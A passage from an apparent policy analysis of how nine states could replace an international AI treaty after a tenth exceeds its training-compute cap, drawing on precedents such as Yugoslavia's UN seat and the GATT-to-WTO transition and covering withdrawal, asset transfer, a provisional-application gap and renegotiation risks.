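Members can also refuse to accept that a state is the member it claims to be. When Yugoslavia broke up, Serbia and Montenegro formed a smaller federation and claimed Yugoslavia's seat in the United Nations. Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's seat a few months earlier with almost no objection. But in September 1992, on the Security Council's recommendation, the General Assembly decided that the new federation could not automatically continue Yugoslavia's membership. It had to apply as a new member and could not take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime.

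Other organisations followed. In June 1992, GATT's council had told the federation's representative not to take part in its business. A year later, the council cited the Assembly's decision and told the federation to apply for membership, according to the WTO.

The UN's decision left Yugoslavia's status unclear for eight years. A week after the vote, the UN's legal counsel advised that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership, so its nameplate stayed in the hall and its old flag still flew outside. Yugoslavia joined as a new member in November 2000, and the International Court of Justice then had to decide whether it had been a member before that. In 2004 the Court dismissed the cases Yugoslavia had brought over NATO's 1999 bombing, because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it sued. Yet in 2007 the Court ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because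 the Court had already decided in 1996 that it had jurisdiction.

None of this would help the nine much, because the UN's reasoning depended on the old Yugoslavia having ceased to exist, and a state that exceeds a training cap is still the same state. The case is more useful as a warning about vague wording. If the nine re-found their agreement, they should specify whether the home state is a member, a former member or an applicant, and which duties it has in each role.

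### Leaving the old treaty and moving its assets

Signing a new treaty does not release the nine from the old one. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, a state that belongs to both still owes its old duties to a state that belongs only to the first. Until they withdrew from the old treaty, the nine would therefore have to keep selling chips to the home state, unless its breach justified stopping. Moore suggests the WTO's negotiators may have called GATT 1994 "legally distinct" to avoid having it treated as a successor under this rule, but he doubts the label was enough.

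The MIRI draft would make leaving especially difficult because it requires withdrawing members to give 12 months' notice and surrender their chips. MIRI wrote these terms with a dangerous state in mind, but they would apply equally to members that left to set up a stricter agreement. The Executive Council would also have to approve where the chips went, so a breaching United States or China could obstruct the transfer. Exempting members that leave to join a successor agreement with the same cap or a lower one could fix this.

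Ratification would take longer than signature, because an American treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and other governments need a vote in parliament. To prevent any one member from holding up the rest, the nine could bring the new agreement into force after seven ratifications, provided those seven held most of the group's computing power.

The transfer of property from GATT to the WTO is a useful model. The WTO took over all of GATT's assets and liabilities from the first day. The existing staff ran both bodies until the WTO gave them new contracts, which it had to do within six months. A single budget covered both organisations, so a country that belonged to both paid only once. GATT's records moved to the WTO when the old treaty ended. The transfer worked because GATT's members had agreed to it. In an AI agreement, the home state could contest almost every part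 of such a transfer.

| Item | What the nine can do | How the home state can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and other staff | Offer them new contracts | Keep its own nationals, or insist that staff owe secrecy to the old body |
| Funds | Pay future dues to the new body | Ask a court or arbitrator to freeze the old accounts |
| Inspection data | Consent to sharing data on their own sites | Object to sharing data on its sites, and keep what it knows about theirs |
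| Chip register | Copy it and check the chips on their territory | Stop reporting, so that its own entries go out of date |
| Model rights | Lock the models again with new keys | Claim ownership, and run any copy on its own soil |

The home state might struggle to find a court that can hear its case. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China has done in general. An arbitration clause in the old treaty would give the home state a better chance. It could also argue that, as the only remaining member, it now controls the old organisation and can instruct its bank.

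Physical possession of shared assets may matter more than any judgment about who owns them. The East African Community, which ran railways, an airline and ports for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, collapsed in 1977, and the three governments did not agree on how to divide its assets until 1984. A seven-year dispute over who owns an AI model would outlast the model's usefulness.

Forethought's draft is particularly weak on ownership because the project itself would own the models and all other intellectual property. If eight founders left, those rights would stay with an organisation in which the breacher was the only founder. The founding treaty should therefore provide that models, keys and data pass to a successor chosen by those founders that inspectors have found compliant. The successor should also take over debts, as the WTO did, so that suppliers and small investors do not lose money over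 a quarrel between governments.

Inspection records need different treatment because operators opened their data centres on the understanding that only the old agreement's inspectors would see certain details. The nine can waive that secrecy for their own sites, but the original agreement would have to permit the transfer of records from the home state's sites. Otherwise the new inspectors might not have access to the logs that proved the breach.

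### Nine states and a two-month gap

Suppose the ten-state agreement has no removal clause, requires consensus for every decision and lets members leave on four months' notice. The inspectors report the run on 1 March, and the home state blocks every response. The other nine states spend the spring negotiating.

| Date | What happens | Cap on the nine | Right to inspect the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
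| 1 March | Inspectors report the run | Old agreement | Yes |
| 1 June | The nine sign a new agreement and give notice under the old one | Old agreement | Yes |
| 1 October | Their notice runs out | None | No |
| 1 December | The seventh ratification brings the new agreement into force | New agreement, for the seven | No |

From October to December, none of the nine is bound by a cap or required to admit inspectors. In those 61 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times the cap. A developer in Japan or Canada could do this without breaking any treaty, and its government might allow it if the home state was pulling ahead.

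The nine can close this gap with a provisional measure in the new text:

> Each state observes the cap and admits the inspectors from the day it signs, as if this agreement were in force. Its withdrawal from the earlier agreement takes effect only when this agreement binds that state.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty provisionally in this way, and GATT operated provisionally for its entire life. Some constitutions require parliament's approval for this, and a government under such a constitution could make a public promise instead. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. The second sentence of the measure matters more, because a state that never ratified the new agreement would stay under the old one. Each notice of withdrawal would have to state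 the later date.

Re-founding the institution does nothing about the home state. As with expulsion, nobody has a right to inspect the home state once the other nine parties have left, because it is the only remaining party to the old agreement.

The better solution has to be in place before the breach. If the drafters had put the cap and the inspections in one treaty and votes and chip sales in another, the nine could stay in the first and replace only the second. The home state would lose its vote and its chip purchases but would still have to admit inspectors. This works only if the inspectorate belongs to the first treaty and has its own budget and a chief inspector whom no single member can dismiss. If there is only one treaty, the nine could at best offer the home state something like Forethought's good standing, which it would probably refuse.

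### Why some of the nine might not come

Each of the nine has to decide whether to join the new agreement, which is a bigger step than abstaining in a vote on suspension. Allies of the home state might stay in the old one. If three did, there would be one agreement with six members and another with four, and the breacher would probably be the strongest of the four. The breacher could then offer its models or chips to any member that left the six.

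Rival blocs are not always a serious threat. The Soviet Union launched its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it remained small, according to Forethought. Intelsat already covered the world by then and had better technology. An AI bloc built around the United States or China, by contrast, would start with a large share of the world's computing power, and the remaining members would have to keep to the agreement's limits while competing with a bloc that did not.

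The nine may also depend on the state they are leaving, such as the Netherlands for ASML's machines or the United States for NVIDIA's designs. They could stockpile chips and spare parts while they negotiated, but that state would notice and could stop deliveries first.

A new agreement could look less legitimate than the one it replaces. The home state would claim to be defending the original treaty against states that had walked out of it, and some countries outside both agreements would believe it. The nine would have a stronger case if an independent panel had published the evidence, if the new treaty set out what the home state had to do to join, and if they had not also used the new treaty to give themselves more votes.

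Some members would certainly try to use the renegotiation to get better terms for themselves. Intelsat's smaller members used theirs to cut American power, but that was its purpose, whereas the nine would be negotiating in a hurry with a dangerous run under way. Norway might ask for cheaper chips, and South Korea for a larger share of the inspectors' contracts. Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argued that bargaining in trade rounds has usually begun under formal equality and ended based on power. In an AI re-founding, the strongest of the nine could likewise impose terms on the weakest to get the text finished.

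In his later article, Steinberg traces the WTO's deadlock partly to the power play. Developing countries that had to accept the same duties as rich ones began to demand more in return, and formed lasting coalitions to block what they disliked. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the all-or-nothing package and the consensus rule also weakened support for the WTO in the United States, which they describe as having informally left the organisation under Trump. If a state forces others to join an agreement, they may therefore stop supporting it, and so may the state that forced them.

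The nine can limit the bargaining by copying the old text word for word and changing only the list of parties, the voting rules and the removal clause. GATT 1994 similarly took most of its content from GATT 1947. The nine could also agree beforehand to discuss no other changes until the new treaty has been in force for a year. Norway could still refuse to sign, but if the treaty needed only seven ratifications to enter into force, the others could go ahead without it.
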